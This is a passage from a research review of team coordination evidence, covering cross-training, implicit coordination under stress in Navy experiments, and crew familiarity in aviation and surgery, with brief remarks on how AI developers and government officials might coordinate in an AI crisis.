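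That is discouraging, because success was most strongly related to adjusting during the hunt, then to backup plans, and least to deliberate planning. With so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a general request to plan mostly produces a main plan, the kind of planning least related to success. Organisers who want teams to think about surprises would do better to ask specifically what might go wrong and what the team would do then.

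Even planning for surprises may be useful only up to a point. *Team Adaptiveness in Dynamic Contexts*, a study of airline crews in a flight simulator, reports that crews did more contingency planning during routine periods than during non-routine ones. Crews that did some adapted better afterwards than crews that did little, but crews that did a lot adapted worse. The cause is uncertain. Planning at length may distract a crew or commit it to the wrong expectations, but it is also possible that crews plan more when they are already struggling.

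Changing a plan midway can itself confuse a team. In a three-year study summarised by LaJoie and Sterling, Xiao and colleagues watched emergency medical teams perform 48 intubations (putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe). In urgent cases the teams often tried novel techniques and changed their plans, which could leave members with conflicting ideas of what was happening. The researchers recommended separate procedures for urgent and non-urgent cases, so that everyone would know what to expect under pressure. Agreeing beforehand on how to announce a change of plan might help for the same reason, even when nobody can foresee the change.

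### Debriefs

A debrief after a task lets team members review their work and compare what they expected with what happened. Rasker, Post and Schraagen, in *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback*, call this team self-correction and distinguish it from performance monitoring, in which members give one another feedback during the task.

Zaccaro and colleagues argue that teams need to discuss how they reached their decisions as well as the outcomes. One person can learn by reflecting silently, but teammates can't use a lesson until someone says it aloud. These discussions are hard to do well because members may see no need for them after a success and may look for someone to blame after a failure. A team that has just succeeded at a routine task could therefore miss its best chance to find out that its members succeeded for different reasons, or would have disagreed if conditions had changed.

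For crisis planning, a debrief has an advantage over a briefing because the leader doesn't need to know the answer in advance. If members end an exercise by explaining what they thought was happening at each point, they can discover differences in their understanding that a smooth performance would hide. They need to discuss their reasoning, because they would learn little about one another from a list of errors, even though it would improve the plan.

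### What planning leaves behind

The studies measured different results of planning, and most of them followed teams only through the task they had just prepared for.

| Study | What the researchers measured | How long they followed the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A common account of how to do the task together | Missions in one simulation |
| Stout and colleagues | The quality of planning, and a common account of the task | Four segments of a simulated mission |
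| Orasanu and Fischer | Plans and reasoning that pilots stated aloud | One flight of 60 to 90 minutes |
| DeChurch and Haas | Planning before and during the task | One scavenger hunt |
| Randall and colleagues | A common account of strategic priorities | About 25 minutes in the second city |

*The influence of team knowledge and formal plans on episodic team process-performance relationships* (Mathieu and Schulze, 2006) separated plans from knowledge more directly, examining both in 29 student teams that competed in a business simulation over four periods. The results gave only mixed support to the paper's theory of how each affects a team's work.

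None of the measures in the table directly tests whether members know how their teammates reason. Similar mental models may help two people predict each other, but a person can also predict a teammate they disagree with, as the anaesthetist does in the surgical example. Researchers could test this knowledge of teammates' reasoning by describing a situation the team has never discussed, asking each member to predict what a particular teammate would do and why, and comparing the predictions with the teammate's own answers.

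Knowledge of how particular colleagues think may be especially useful when a plan no longer applies, but it may also be the hardest to preserve. A written plan can stay on file for years, and new staff can read about the team's priorities if someone has recorded them with the reasons behind them. Knowledge of how a colleague thinks is lost when that colleague leaves. A tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an unfolding scenario, could produce a plan, an understanding of priorities and knowledge of colleagues, but the experiments on briefing and planning provide little evidence of how much would remain after a year.

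## Does learning each other's jobs improve coordination?

Cross-training teaches team members about one another's jobs. In most experiments it helped teams better understand how their roles fit together, and in some it also improved their results. However, it leaves members less time to practise their own jobs, and training that rehearses coordination directly seems to improve performance more.

Knowledge of a colleague's job, which psychologists call interpositional knowledge, still applies when someone else takes over that job, unlike insight into how that particular colleague thinks. It should also remain useful when a plan no longer applies. For example, a nurse who knows what surgeons have to decide can use that knowledge in an unplanned operation.

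### Three depths of cross-training

Researchers distinguish three depths of cross-training:

- In positional clarification, members hear or read what a teammate's job involves.
- In positional modelling, they watch someone do the job.
- In positional rotation, they do the job themselves, usually in a simulator.

For example, a pharmacist could learn the steps and equipment for intubation from a talk. Watching a doctor do it would also show the pace of the work, and trying it on a mannequin would show how little attention the doctor has left for questions. Trying the job, known as rotation, usually takes the longest, so it matters whether a talk would be enough.

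### How role knowledge could help

Suppose a doctor is about to intubate a critically ill patient and must first choose a drug to relax the patient's muscles. One common choice, suxamethonium, can stop the heart if the patient's potassium is already high. The pharmacist notices a high potassium level on a laboratory report and mentions it before the doctor picks a drug.

The pharmacist already knew that the drug was dangerous, but also needed to know enough about the doctor's job to see that this decision came next, and how soon. Without that knowledge, the potassium level would be one figure among dozens on the report, and the doctor might hear of it too late. Mentioning the level unasked is a form of implicit coordination, which *Teamwork in multi-person systems* (Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers) also attributes to shared mental models.

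Cross-training improves results in this way only if it improves members' knowledge of each other's jobs, that knowledge changes how they coordinate, and the better coordination affects the outcome. The second step can fail if, for example, the pharmacist knows what information the doctor needs but is too busy to give it or hesitates to interrupt.

### What the experiments found

In an early test published in 1996, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues had 80 male students fly simulated fighter missions in pairs, with or without cross-training and under high or low workload. Cross-trained pairs had better teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers had expected cross-training to help more under high workload, but did not find this.

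Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, followed this up with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. They found that positional rotation was effective, and this time the benefit was greater under high workload. Each of these experiments had only about ten teams for each combination of training and workload, too few to settle whether the benefit depends on workload.

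*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments with computer simulations, one with 45 teams and the other with 49. In both, cross-training gave members more similar models of how the team should interact. Teams with more similar models performed better, and better coordination accounted for the connection. The experiments gave different results on how deep the training had to be to improve the models, and neither established why cross-training helped.

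These results fit the proposed mechanism, but they are stronger evidence for the effect of training than for the effect of coordination on performance. As in the tank-platoon experiment, the researchers controlled only the training, so ability could still explain part of the link between coordination and performance.

*The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000), a dissertation by one of the co-authors, studied 45 three-person student teams flying simulated helicopter missions, probably the same teams as in the first of the two experiments. Members either heard about one another's roles or watched them performed. Cross-training made their mental models both more similar and more accurate, but only accuracy predicted how well a team coordinated. This suggests that understanding teammates' jobs correctly mattered more than agreeing about them. But an experiment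 with 45 teams would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about half the time, so similarity may have had an effect that Sabella could not detect.

Sabella also found that neither similarity nor accuracy predicted backup behaviour, which means helping a teammate or taking over part of their work. This is surprising, because people would seem to need to know a job most when they have to step into it. Cross-training was also no more useful in complex environments than in simple ones. Given this and the conflicting results on workload, there is little basis for assuming that cross-training helps most when conditions are hard.

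*Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* (Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2000) tested a "conceptual" form of cross-training intended to take less time. According to the UCSD Department of Psychiatry's reading guide *Cross Training*, full cross-training greatly improved members' knowledge of one another's jobs and had some advantages for performance, while the conceptual form had little benefit. Cooke and her co-authors suggested that people may need to learn what a teammate's task involves before they can learn how to work with that teammate. A short version may still work for some tasks, since Sabella's teams benefited from training in which nobody practised a teammate's job, but planners should not assume that a slide presentation on "who does what" will be enough.

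### Why the pooled results favour coordination training

*Testing Three Team Training Strategies In Intact Teams* (Salas, Nichols and Driskell, 2007) pooled earlier studies to compare cross-training with two alternatives. Coordination and adaptation training teaches members to change how they work together, for instance by sending information without being asked when the team gets busy. Guided self-correction is a debrief with a facilitator. Team training as a whole had a small to moderate benefit, and two different analyses indicated that coordination and adaptation training contributed the most.

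This is consistent with the experiments, which mostly compared cross-training with no cross-training. Salas and colleagues asked which part of a training programme makes the most difference. Cross-training could help and still be a poor use of a team's time if another kind of training would help more.

Coordination training also has fewer steps between the lesson and the result. Suppose that training correlates at 0.4 with whatever it teaches directly, knowledge at 0.4 with coordination, and coordination at 0.4 with performance. If cross-training works only by improving knowledge, its expected correlation with performance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. Coordination training skips the step from knowledge to coordination, so its expected correlation is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In the hospital example, a pharmacist who has practised speaking up is more likely to do so than one who has only learned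 what doctors need to know.

The early experiments found larger effects on performance than this calculation would suggest, which may be partly because they were small. When researchers compare 20 cross-trained teams with 20 others, the difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, an experiment of this size will find a significant difference only when chance exaggerates the effect.

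The ranking of the three kinds of training is not firm either. The studies used different tasks and measures, so a method may look better because researchers tested it on a task that suited it. The categories also overlap. Paris and colleagues list both cross-training and coordination training as ways to teach the same skills, including communication and adaptability, and a good coordination course would probably teach members something about one another's jobs. Salas and colleagues limit their conclusion to the evidence "at this time". *Training adaptive teams* later reported an experiment comparing cross-training with perturbation training, which disrupts a team's usual interactions during practice.

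### What cross-training costs

Learning a teammate's job leaves team members less time to practise their own. McCann and colleagues (2000) tested this trade-off with a simulated naval surveillance task. All the teams had three training sessions. Members of cross-trained teams spent one session in each of the three positions, while members of the other teams spent all three sessions in their own position.

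The cross-trained teams improved more slowly during training and never reached the level of the control teams in the time-pressured exercises that followed. But when the researchers moved members of some teams into a different position without warning, performance fell significantly in the teams without cross-training and held steady in the cross-trained teams.

In this experiment, cross-trained teams did worse in normal conditions but better when people had to change places. The researchers had reshuffled the cross-trained teams but not the control teams, so lost practice may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, the result suggests that cross-training is more useful where a key person might be absent or one member might have to take over from another, and less useful where each specialist will stay in place and needs all the practice available.

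Learning several jobs can also overload people. Pryor found in *Cross-training in virtual teams* that neither rotation nor clarification improved the performance of remote teams. Pryor suggests that members may have had too much to absorb, or that the training was too weak. The second explanation is plausible because the training did not significantly affect members' knowledge of one another's jobs, which it was supposed to improve. It did affect the teams' transactive memory, their knowledge of who knows what.

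That may be the more realistic goal for a group of specialists, because trying to make them interchangeable would lose the expertise that made the team useful. A little knowledge can also mislead, since someone who has spent an hour in a colleague's job may predict the colleague's easy decisions well and not notice that they predict the hard ones badly.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are a useful test because their staff train separately for years and cannot simply exchange jobs. In *Effects of Cross-Training on Medical Teams' Teamwork and Collaboration*, Hedges, Johnson and colleagues (2019) paired trainee physicians with trainee pharmacists and randomly assigned the pairs to learn either their own profession's task or their partner's. The pharmacist's task was to calculate a drug dose and the physician's was to intubate. Each pair then treated a critically ill simulated patient,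 either in their own roles or in each other's. Teamwork scores rose by 6.11 per cent in the cross-trained pairs and by 3.24 per cent in the others.

This comparison is fairer to cross-training than the naval one, because the researchers tested both groups in their own roles after the same kinds of training. But the difference was less than three percentage points, and they measured it right after the simulation. They did not test whether it lasted or whether patients benefited.

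More recent hospital studies are encouraging, but most are weaker evidence. *A simulation-based role-reversal training program improves knowledge, skills, and job satisfaction* reports that scrub nurses who assist with operations inside blood vessels said they had become better at anticipating surgeons' needs. The theory predicts this benefit, but the nurses were judging themselves. *Role swapping between nurses and physicians in simulated endoscopy training enhances collaboration* (Borrelli de Andreis, Vadalà di Prampero and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with 22 participants, also reports better teamwork. Bäker and colleagues (2023), whose work the San Diego guide summarises, studied a course for leaders of medical teams with several specialties. Afterwards, outside assessors as well as participants reported better communication and leadership.

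Some staff dislike changing roles. *Authentic roles matter*, a study based on observation and 16 interviews in a Danish intensive care unit, found that physicians and nurses felt safer speaking up in simulations when they did not have to play another profession. This matters because knowing what a colleague needs doesn't help the team if a member is afraid to say it. By contrast, *Building collaborative prescribers*, which describes a programme for pharmacy and medical students, proposes role exchange as a way for students to take part on more equal terms and appreciate one another's abilities, after noting complaints that joint training can reinforce power imbalances between professions. Both could be right, since students have less of a reputation to protect than senior staff.

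### How much role knowledge is enough?

Paris and colleagues wrote in 2000 that researchers still needed to find out how much shared knowledge a team's task requires, and later experiments have not given a general answer. In the hospital example, the pharmacist needed to know which decision the doctor faced next, what information could change it, and when it would be too late to change, but not how to insert a breathing tube. This suggests that team members could learn that much about every job that depends on theirs and skip the rest.

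In an AI crisis, it would help an official to know that a developer may have to decide within hours whether to withdraw a model, what evidence would change that decision, and how long the evidence takes to collect. The official would not need to know how to train a model. The developer would need to know which decisions the official can make alone and which need a minister. Staff exchanges between AI developers and government could teach more than this, but they would reach few people.

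Cooke's results are a reason for caution, because people may not retain this kind of knowledge unless they also learn something of the work behind it. Paris and colleagues point out that task forces, whose members and tasks both change, need skills that members can take from one team to another, such as planning and communication. A crisis group with high turnover might therefore gain more from practising those skills than from studying its current members' jobs in detail.

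Officials and developers could swap roles for an hour in a tabletop exercise, an easy form of rotation that would let them practise each other's decisions without needing each other's technical skills. But the Danish interviews suggest that senior people may speak less freely when they have to play an unfamiliar role in front of those who do it for a living. Organisers could limit this problem by holding the swap in a small session beforehand and letting everyone keep their own role in the main exercise.

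## How do teams coordinate under stress without talking?

In theory, a team under pressure can save time if members send each other information before anyone asks for it. In a 1990s experiment sponsored by the US Navy, teams trained to do this improved their performance. However, the best teams talked more than the worst ones, and teams generally talked more when the work became harder. Silence is also risky in an unfamiliar situation, because a quiet colleague may agree, have noticed nothing, or be too busy to object.

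### From asking to anticipating

A pharmacist who mentions a patient's potassium level before the doctor asks is coordinating implicitly. Coordination is explicit if the doctor has to ask, or if the two agree beforehand who should check. Kleinman and Serfaty proposed in 1989 that teams shift from explicit to implicit coordination as their workload rises, provided the members share an understanding of the situation.

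Volunteering information instead of waiting for a request saves time and attention. With a request, the doctor has to notice that a piece of information is missing, ask for it and wait, and the pharmacist has to stop working, understand the question and answer it. If the pharmacist volunteers the information, one message replaces two and the doctor never has to wait. But a pharmacist who knows too little about the doctor's job could send too many irrelevant facts just when the doctor has the least time to sort through them.

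Researchers measure the shift with the anticipation ratio, which is the number of messages that give information (transfers) divided by the number that ask for it (requests). If members shared information only when asked, and each request brought one answer, the ratio would be 1. A team with 30 transfers and 10 requests has a ratio of 3. Even if 10 of those transfers answered requests, members sent the other 20 without being asked.

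The ratio can also rise for bad reasons. If the members of this team become reluctant to ask questions, requests might fall from 10 to 4, and transfers from 30 to 24 because there are fewer questions to answer. The ratio would double to 6, although nobody is volunteering more information and six questions have gone unasked. Useless chatter would also raise it. A high ratio therefore means that members send more than their teammates request, whether or not their teammates need it.

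### The Navy's training experiment

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. For one of its experiments, the company Alphatech formed 59 military officers and one civilian into 12 teams of five. Each team had a leader and four subordinates, who watched simulated displays of the Arabian Gulf and worked out which aircraft and ships might be hostile. Every team completed one low-stress and one high-stress scenario, and later another of each. The high-stress scenarios had more aircraft and ships, whose intentions were harder to judge.

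Between the two pairs of scenarios, the teams had different training:

- Four teams had no further training.
- Four teams learned to recognise signs of stress and to adapt how they coordinated. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practised in two extra scenarios.
- Four teams had the same training, and the experimenters also prompted their leaders every three minutes to tell the team how they saw the situation. After each update, members needed to report only what did not fit it.

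Entin and Serfaty (1999), now a standard reference on implicit coordination, reported that teams given this training performed better than untrained teams, and that greater use of implicit coordination was associated with fewer errors under heavy workload. Serfaty (1996) had earlier reported, in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, that the training helped most under high stress.

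*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) includes enough of the data to check these claims. Green, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, analysed the results of all 12 teams, six of which took part there. Observers had rated each team's performance from 1 to 7.

| Training | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
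| None | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 |
| Coordination training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 |
| Coordination training with leader updates | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 |

If training made no difference, chance would produce differences this large in only about one in a hundred experiments. That figure overstates the certainty, because Green counted each team's low-stress and high-stress scores as separate evidence, as if there had been 24 teams. The trained teams' extra practice is a smaller concern, because the untrained teams barely improved between their first and second pairs of scenarios. Two more scenarios alone would probably not have helped the trained teams much.

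Teams that received the leader updates finished far ahead, but they had been almost as far ahead before the training began. They gained only 0.12 points more than teams that had the training without updates, which is far too little to show that the updates helped.

The observers may also have affected the results. Each site had its own pair, and the pairs' scores followed different patterns, so Green questioned whether some differences between teams came from the observers. Anyone listening to a team would also have known whether its leader was giving regular updates.

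Green found no conclusive effect of stress on performance. The data also don't support Serfaty's claim that the training helped most under high stress. Teams that had the training without updates improved more in the low-stress scenarios, while teams with updates improved about equally at both stress levels. Green did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Because the gain was large, twelve teams are enough to suggest that the training helped, but too few to show how much it helped, which part of it mattered, or whether it helped more under stress. In a simple comparison of two groups of four teams, a difference has to be about 1.7 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so an experiment this small would miss many useful effects.

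### The best teams talked more

The Navy experiment's findings differed from what the theory is often taken to mean, that good teams are quiet. On the podcast MindWorks with Serfaty, for example, one speaker says good teams "didn't talk as much as poor teams" because they mentioned only what was important. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) compared the four best of the experiment's 12 teams with the three worst, using the scenarios after the training.

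| Messages per minute | Four best teams | Three worst teams |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| Requests by the leader | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Requests by subordinates | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Acknowledgements | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| Total | 7.67 | 6.25 |

The best teams exchanged about 1.4 more messages a minute than the worst. More than half of the extra messages were acknowledgements, such as "roger" or "aye aye", and most of the rest were transfers. An acknowledgement contains almost no information about the ships and aircraft, but the sender learns from it that the message has arrived and need not be repeated.

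Both groups made almost the same number of requests in total, but in the best teams subordinates asked for less, as the theory predicts, while leaders asked for more. Sperry suggests that these leaders had a better idea of what they needed to know. A weaker leader might ask only for the bearing and range of a threatening aircraft, while a stronger one would also ask about its altitude, its earlier track and its radar signals.

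These questions lowered the anticipation ratio in the best teams. For information going to the leader, the ratio was 1.7 in the best teams and 3.4 in the worst, although subordinates in the best teams sent their leaders slightly more. Leaders in the best teams asked for more than twice as much information as those in the worst, so the difference in ratios doesn't mean that the worst teams anticipated their leaders' needs twice as well. A planner who trained leaders to score well on this measure might teach them to stop asking good questions.

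The teams also talked more under stress. From the low-stress to the high-stress scenarios, transfers rose by 30 per cent, from 2.9 to 3.8 a minute, but requests rose by 48 per cent, from 1.6 to 2.3. As workload increased during a scenario, the anticipation ratio rose under low stress, from 1.7 in the first part to 2.0 in the second and 2.3 in the third. Under high stress it fell from 2.1 to 1.6 and then 1.4, although this is where the theory predicts the clearest move towards anticipation.

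Kleinman and Serfaty's work suggests a reason. According to Nova's (2004) summary, *Empirical findings about team coordination*, they also held that uncertainty about the task makes a team less able to coordinate implicitly, so its members have to talk more. If the theory is right, the heavier workload in the high-stress scenarios pushed teams to anticipate more, while the greater ambiguity pushed them to ask more questions. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate the two effects.

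Observers also rated the teams' coordination on the same 1-to-7 scale. Under high stress, the rating fell from 6.2 to 5.7 in the best teams and from 3.5 to 2.0 in the worst. Green's analysis had found no reliable effect of stress, but it averaged 15 aspects of teamwork over all 12 teams, which may have hidden a real decline in coordination.

Sperry's comparison covers only seven teams and 56 measures of communication, of which about three would differ significantly by chance alone. The four best teams probably included several whose leaders gave regular updates, since teams with such leaders had by far the highest scores. One update every three minutes adds a third of a message per minute, which could account for much of the 0.46 difference between the leaders' rates of transfers. The figures are good evidence against the idea that effective teams must be quiet, but they do not establish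 that talking more made these teams better.

### What silence can hide

A leader's updates let team members report only what does not fit the leader's account, so silence should mean that everyone agrees. But members may also stay quiet because they have missed something, are overloaded, or do not want to contradict a superior. Suppose the leader announces that an approaching aircraft is hostile, but one operator's screen shows it climbing away. If the operator says nothing, assuming that the leader has already seen this, the team will miss evidence that could change its mind.

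Sperry reports that in an earlier experiment in the same programme, teams whose leaders shared their current assessment coordinated less explicitly but made more errors. Members may have adopted the leader's view too readily. Green therefore recommended training subordinates to speak up when they disagree, since one of them may have critical information that the leader lacks. Updates might also work better if leaders said what they were unsure of and asked for evidence against their view.

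More recently, *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (David, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) examined emergency medical teams before and after simulation training, separating periods of orderly, predictable coordination from disordered ones. In the disordered periods, high-performing teams kept to some standard behaviours but also monitored one another and spoke up without prompting. Low-performing teams showed less initiative. This suggests that good teams combine silent watching with open speech when a pattern of work breaks down. It does not prove that speaking up improved performance, because better clinicians may simply have more worth saying.

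An early conversation can sometimes replace a later one, as it seemed to for the better two-person airline crews that Orasanu and Fischer recorded. But a crew can rely on an earlier conversation only if it covered the problem they now have.

*Teamwork in Acute Care Teams*, Zimmermann's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Neuchâtel, includes a systematic review of implicit coordination across many kinds of team. The review aimed to explain why results on the subject are sometimes inconclusive. One reason may be that researchers count different things. Sperry counts an unprompted message as implicit coordination, while another study in Zimmermann's thesis measured the share of tasks that a team coordinated without speaking. A team that constantly volunteered information would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

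Another study followed medical teams through repeated simulations of the same emergency to see how their communication changed as the task became familiar. Team members can leave more unsaid as they learn what to expect of the task and of one another, but a new kind of emergency limits this implicit coordination because they haven't practised for it. They may still know who does what, but they have to talk to find out whether they see the problem in the same way.

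### When to anticipate and when to ask

The theory and these findings suggest that the choice depends mainly on whether members already understand the situation the same way, and only then on how busy they are.

| Situation | What should work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem, heavy workload | Sending information unprompted, with brief acknowledgements | Members send too much, or send it to the wrong person |
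| Unfamiliar problem, some time to talk | Saying what each member sees, expects and doubts | Discussion delays action |
| Unfamiliar problem, very little time | Short updates from the leader, with a direct request for objections | Members accept a wrong account |
| Familiar problem, unreliable communications | A common display, so that members need fewer messages | Everyone relies on a display that is wrong or out of date |

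The last row follows from another point in Nova's summary, that a central display or common map supports implicit coordination, so delayed or lost messages do less harm. This could help organisations working together from different places, although people who see the same facts on a display may still interpret them differently.

In the first hours of an AI crisis, AI developers and officials would probably face both a heavy workload and an unfamiliar problem. They could reduce the workload by agreeing beforehand what each side will send without being asked. For example, a developer could agree to report every change in who has access to a dangerous model, and officials could agree to report every decision that restricts what the developer may do. They would then have more time on calls for questions that nobody could have foreseen, such as whether "contained" means that the model is switched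 off or only that it has no internet access.

Most members of such a group would also have rarely worked together and would be speaking remotely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* describes research by Marlow and colleagues in which better communication was associated with better performance in teams that met face to face and in teams whose members already knew one another. They did not find this link in virtual or unfamiliar teams. They suggest that virtual teams may compensate in other ways, so communication could still matter to them, but a crisis group should not assume that clear messages alone will make up for never having worked together.

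## Do crews and surgical teams that know each other perform better?

Airline crews and surgical teams usually perform better when their members have worked together before. This shared experience, which researchers call team familiarity, may not be the cause, because people who often work together may also have more practice or easier assignments. In one experiment on novel problems, newly mixed teams coped better than teams that had stayed together. Airlines also fly safely with crews who have just met, so standard roles and procedures can evidently replace much of what familiarity provides.

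### Tired crews who had just flown together

The best-known evidence comes from a NASA study of fatigue, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986), in which 20 volunteer airline crews flew a realistic simulator. Half flew it within two or three hours of finishing three days of busy short-haul work, and the other half after at least three days off. The scenario included routine flying and an unexpected mechanical fault that gave the crew a heavy workload.

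The crews who had come straight from work were more tired, but they talked more and an expert observer rated their performance higher. In a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, the researchers explain that most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying as a team, while the rested crews usually had not flown together recently. When the researchers reanalysed the results, recent flying together mattered far more than fatigue, and crews that had recently flown together made fewer serious errors.

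The researchers set out to study fatigue, so they are unlikely to have designed the study to favour familiar crews. But they did not assign crews to be familiar or unfamiliar, and the tired pilots had just spent three days practising their own jobs while the rested pilots had been off duty. The second analysis could separate familiarity from recent practice only through crews that broke the usual pattern, such as rested pilots who had recently flown together, and there can have been only a few of these among the 20 crews.

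Kanki and Foushee (1989) later examined what the crews had said. Pilots who had flown together exchanged and confirmed information more openly, and their first officers took a larger part in discussing the task. Pilots who had not flown together talked more about other subjects, perhaps to get to know each other. Familiarity may have helped crews because first officers were more willing to speak.

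### Accidents on a crew's first day

The US National Transportation Safety Board looked for a similar pattern in real crashes. Its 1994 report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had judged the crew's actions to be a cause or contributing factor. Fewer than half had records of how long the captain and first officer had been flying together. Among those that did, 11 of 15 accidents (73 per cent) happened on the pair's first day together, and seven of 16 (44 per cent) on their first flight.

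These shares mean little without the share of all flights that new pairs make. If 73 per cent of crews on a typical day were new pairs, they would have about 73 per cent of the accidents even if familiarity made no difference. The NTSB therefore asked four airlines how long pairs had stayed together during one month of 1993. If pairs make an average of *n* flights together, about 1/*n* of all flights are a pair's first, or about 5 per cent when *n* is 20.

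| | Share of accidents | Estimated share of all flights or days |
|---|---|---|
| First flight together | 44% (7 of 16) | 2.8% to 10.5% (four airlines) |
| First day together | 73% (11 of 15) | 6.8% to 30.3% (two airlines) |

These figures give a rough estimate of the added risk. Let *a* be the share of accidents that happen on first flights and *p* the share of all flights that are first flights. The accident rate on first flights, divided by the rate on later ones, is

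*a*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *a*)).

With *a* at 0.44, the result is about 7 if *p* is 0.105 and about 27 if *p* is 0.028. It would be surprising if a new colleague made a flight even seven times as dangerous, so something else may have raised the figure.

Missing records may have inflated the shares of accidents on a crew's first flight and first day together, because investigators may have been more likely to note that two pilots had just met than that they had been flying together all week. If every accident with missing records involved an established pair, seven of 37 accidents (19 per cent) would have been on a first flight and 11 of 37 (30 per cent) on a first day. The share for first flights would still exceed all four airlines' estimates, but the share for first days would match the higher of the two estimates for first days. Inexperience may also have contributed, because more than half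 of the first officers were in their first year in that position. The airlines' figures also come from 1993, after all of the accidents.

Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, examined 50 major accidents from 1991 to 2010. Of the 46 with suitable records, 25 (54 per cent) happened on the first day of a pairing. They conclude that less familiar crews had higher accident rates, but they do not estimate how many flights those crews made, so their figures are shares of accidents, not rates.

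Their data also include accidents in which investigators did not blame the pilots. If unfamiliarity causes crew errors, new pairs should be more common in the accidents that involved such errors, but the first-day share was almost the same in both groups. Accidents that have nothing to do with the crew should happen to new pairs about as often as new pairs fly. This suggests that new pairs flew on roughly half of all days, which would make a first-day share of 54 per cent unremarkable. But investigators cleared the pilots in only 16 accidents, so the true share of days on which new pairs flew could easily be as low as a quarter. The accident records are compatible with the simulator result, but they support it much less strongly than the NTSB's 73 per cent suggests.

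### Surgeons and their colleagues

Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005), in *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, used a teaching hospital's records of joint replacements to count how often team members had worked together. Teams with more experience together finished operations faster, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own experience and the hospital's total experience. So familiarity seems to increase speed beyond what individual practice does, though a faster operation is not necessarily better for the patient.

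Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied deaths after heart bypass surgery in Pennsylvania, using data on 38,577 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Patients were less likely to die if their surgeon had recently done more operations at the same hospital. The surgeon's recent operations at other hospitals made no detectable difference.

Huckman and Pisano's result suggests that part of the benefit of a surgeon's practice depends on something at the hospital, because if practice improved only the surgeon's own skill, the benefit should carry over to other hospitals. The surgeon's colleagues could explain this, but so could the equipment or local routines. Causation may also run the other way, with surgeons bringing more of their patients to the hospitals where they get good results.

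Hallet and colleagues (2023) studied 7,893 patients in Ontario who had major surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, pancreas or liver, and counted how often each patient's surgeon and anaesthetist had done such operations together over the previous four years. The median was only one a year. Each additional operation a year went with 5 per cent lower odds of a major complication within 90 days. Overall, 43 per cent of the patients had such a complication, so this is equivalent to a fall to about 42 per cent. The difference is small, but if familiarity is the cause, a hospital might achieve it just by changing the rota.

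### What else could explain the benefit?

In *Crew Familiarity* (2006), a study of normal airline flights, Thomas and Petrilli noted that researchers widely considered familiarity important for safety but had little evidence of how it worked. At least five explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Example in a hospital | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
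| Shared knowledge | A nurse knows this surgeon's usual order of work | Familiar colleagues predict each other's next steps better |
| Trust | A nurse feels able to question the surgeon | Familiar colleagues raise doubts sooner, even if they predict no better |
| Individual practice | People who often work together have also done more operations | The benefit follows each person to a new team |
| Selection | A good surgeon chooses good nurses and keeps them | The benefit disappears when managers assign staff at random |
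| Stable scheduling | Regular teams do planned daytime operations, and mixed teams do emergencies | The benefit disappears when researchers compare similar cases at similar hours |

The surgical studies are evidence that individual practice isn't the whole explanation, but selection and scheduling are harder to rule out. For example, the team for an emergency at three in the morning is whoever is on duty, and the patient is often sicker than one having a planned operation. Randomly assigning staff to regular or changing teams would even out such differences.

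Shared knowledge and trust are also hard to separate, because people usually gain both as they work together. In a two-day simulation by Chidester and Foushee (1988), summarised in the National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination*, crews flew five segments under captains with different personalities. Crews whose captains were domineering but driven to achieve did badly at first and much better by a demanding segment on the second day. The suggested explanation is that the other crew members learned how to cope with such a captain. If so, they learned about a teammate without necessarily coming to like or trust that person more. Crews whose captains lacked both drive and interpersonal skill performed worst throughout, so more time together does not improve every team's performance.

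Familiarity could also improve a team's shared understanding without changing how much that understanding affects performance. This would fit Niler and colleagues' finding that team cognition correlated with performance about equally strongly in new and long-standing teams.

### When mixed teams do better

*Team coordination dynamics* (Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke, 2010) reports an experiment on team familiarity. Three-person teams operated a simulated drone in two sessions. For the second session, members either returned to the same team or joined a different one, so everyone had practised the task but only the intact teams had practised it together. The researchers then introduced "roadblocks", unexpected changes in the task that forced teams to find another way to coordinate.

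The mixed teams coped better. Their coordination was more stable, meaning that disturbances disrupted it less, and teams with more stable coordination overcame more roadblocks. Gorman and his colleagues conclude that the teams without a long history together adapted better.

One possible reason is that the intact teams had settled into one way of working, while people in the mixed teams learned more than one because they had to adjust to new partners. Suppose a drone pilot always gets target details from the same teammate at the same point in a mission. When that routine fails, a pilot who has worked with only one team may wait for the message, while one who has worked with two may be quicker to ask someone else.

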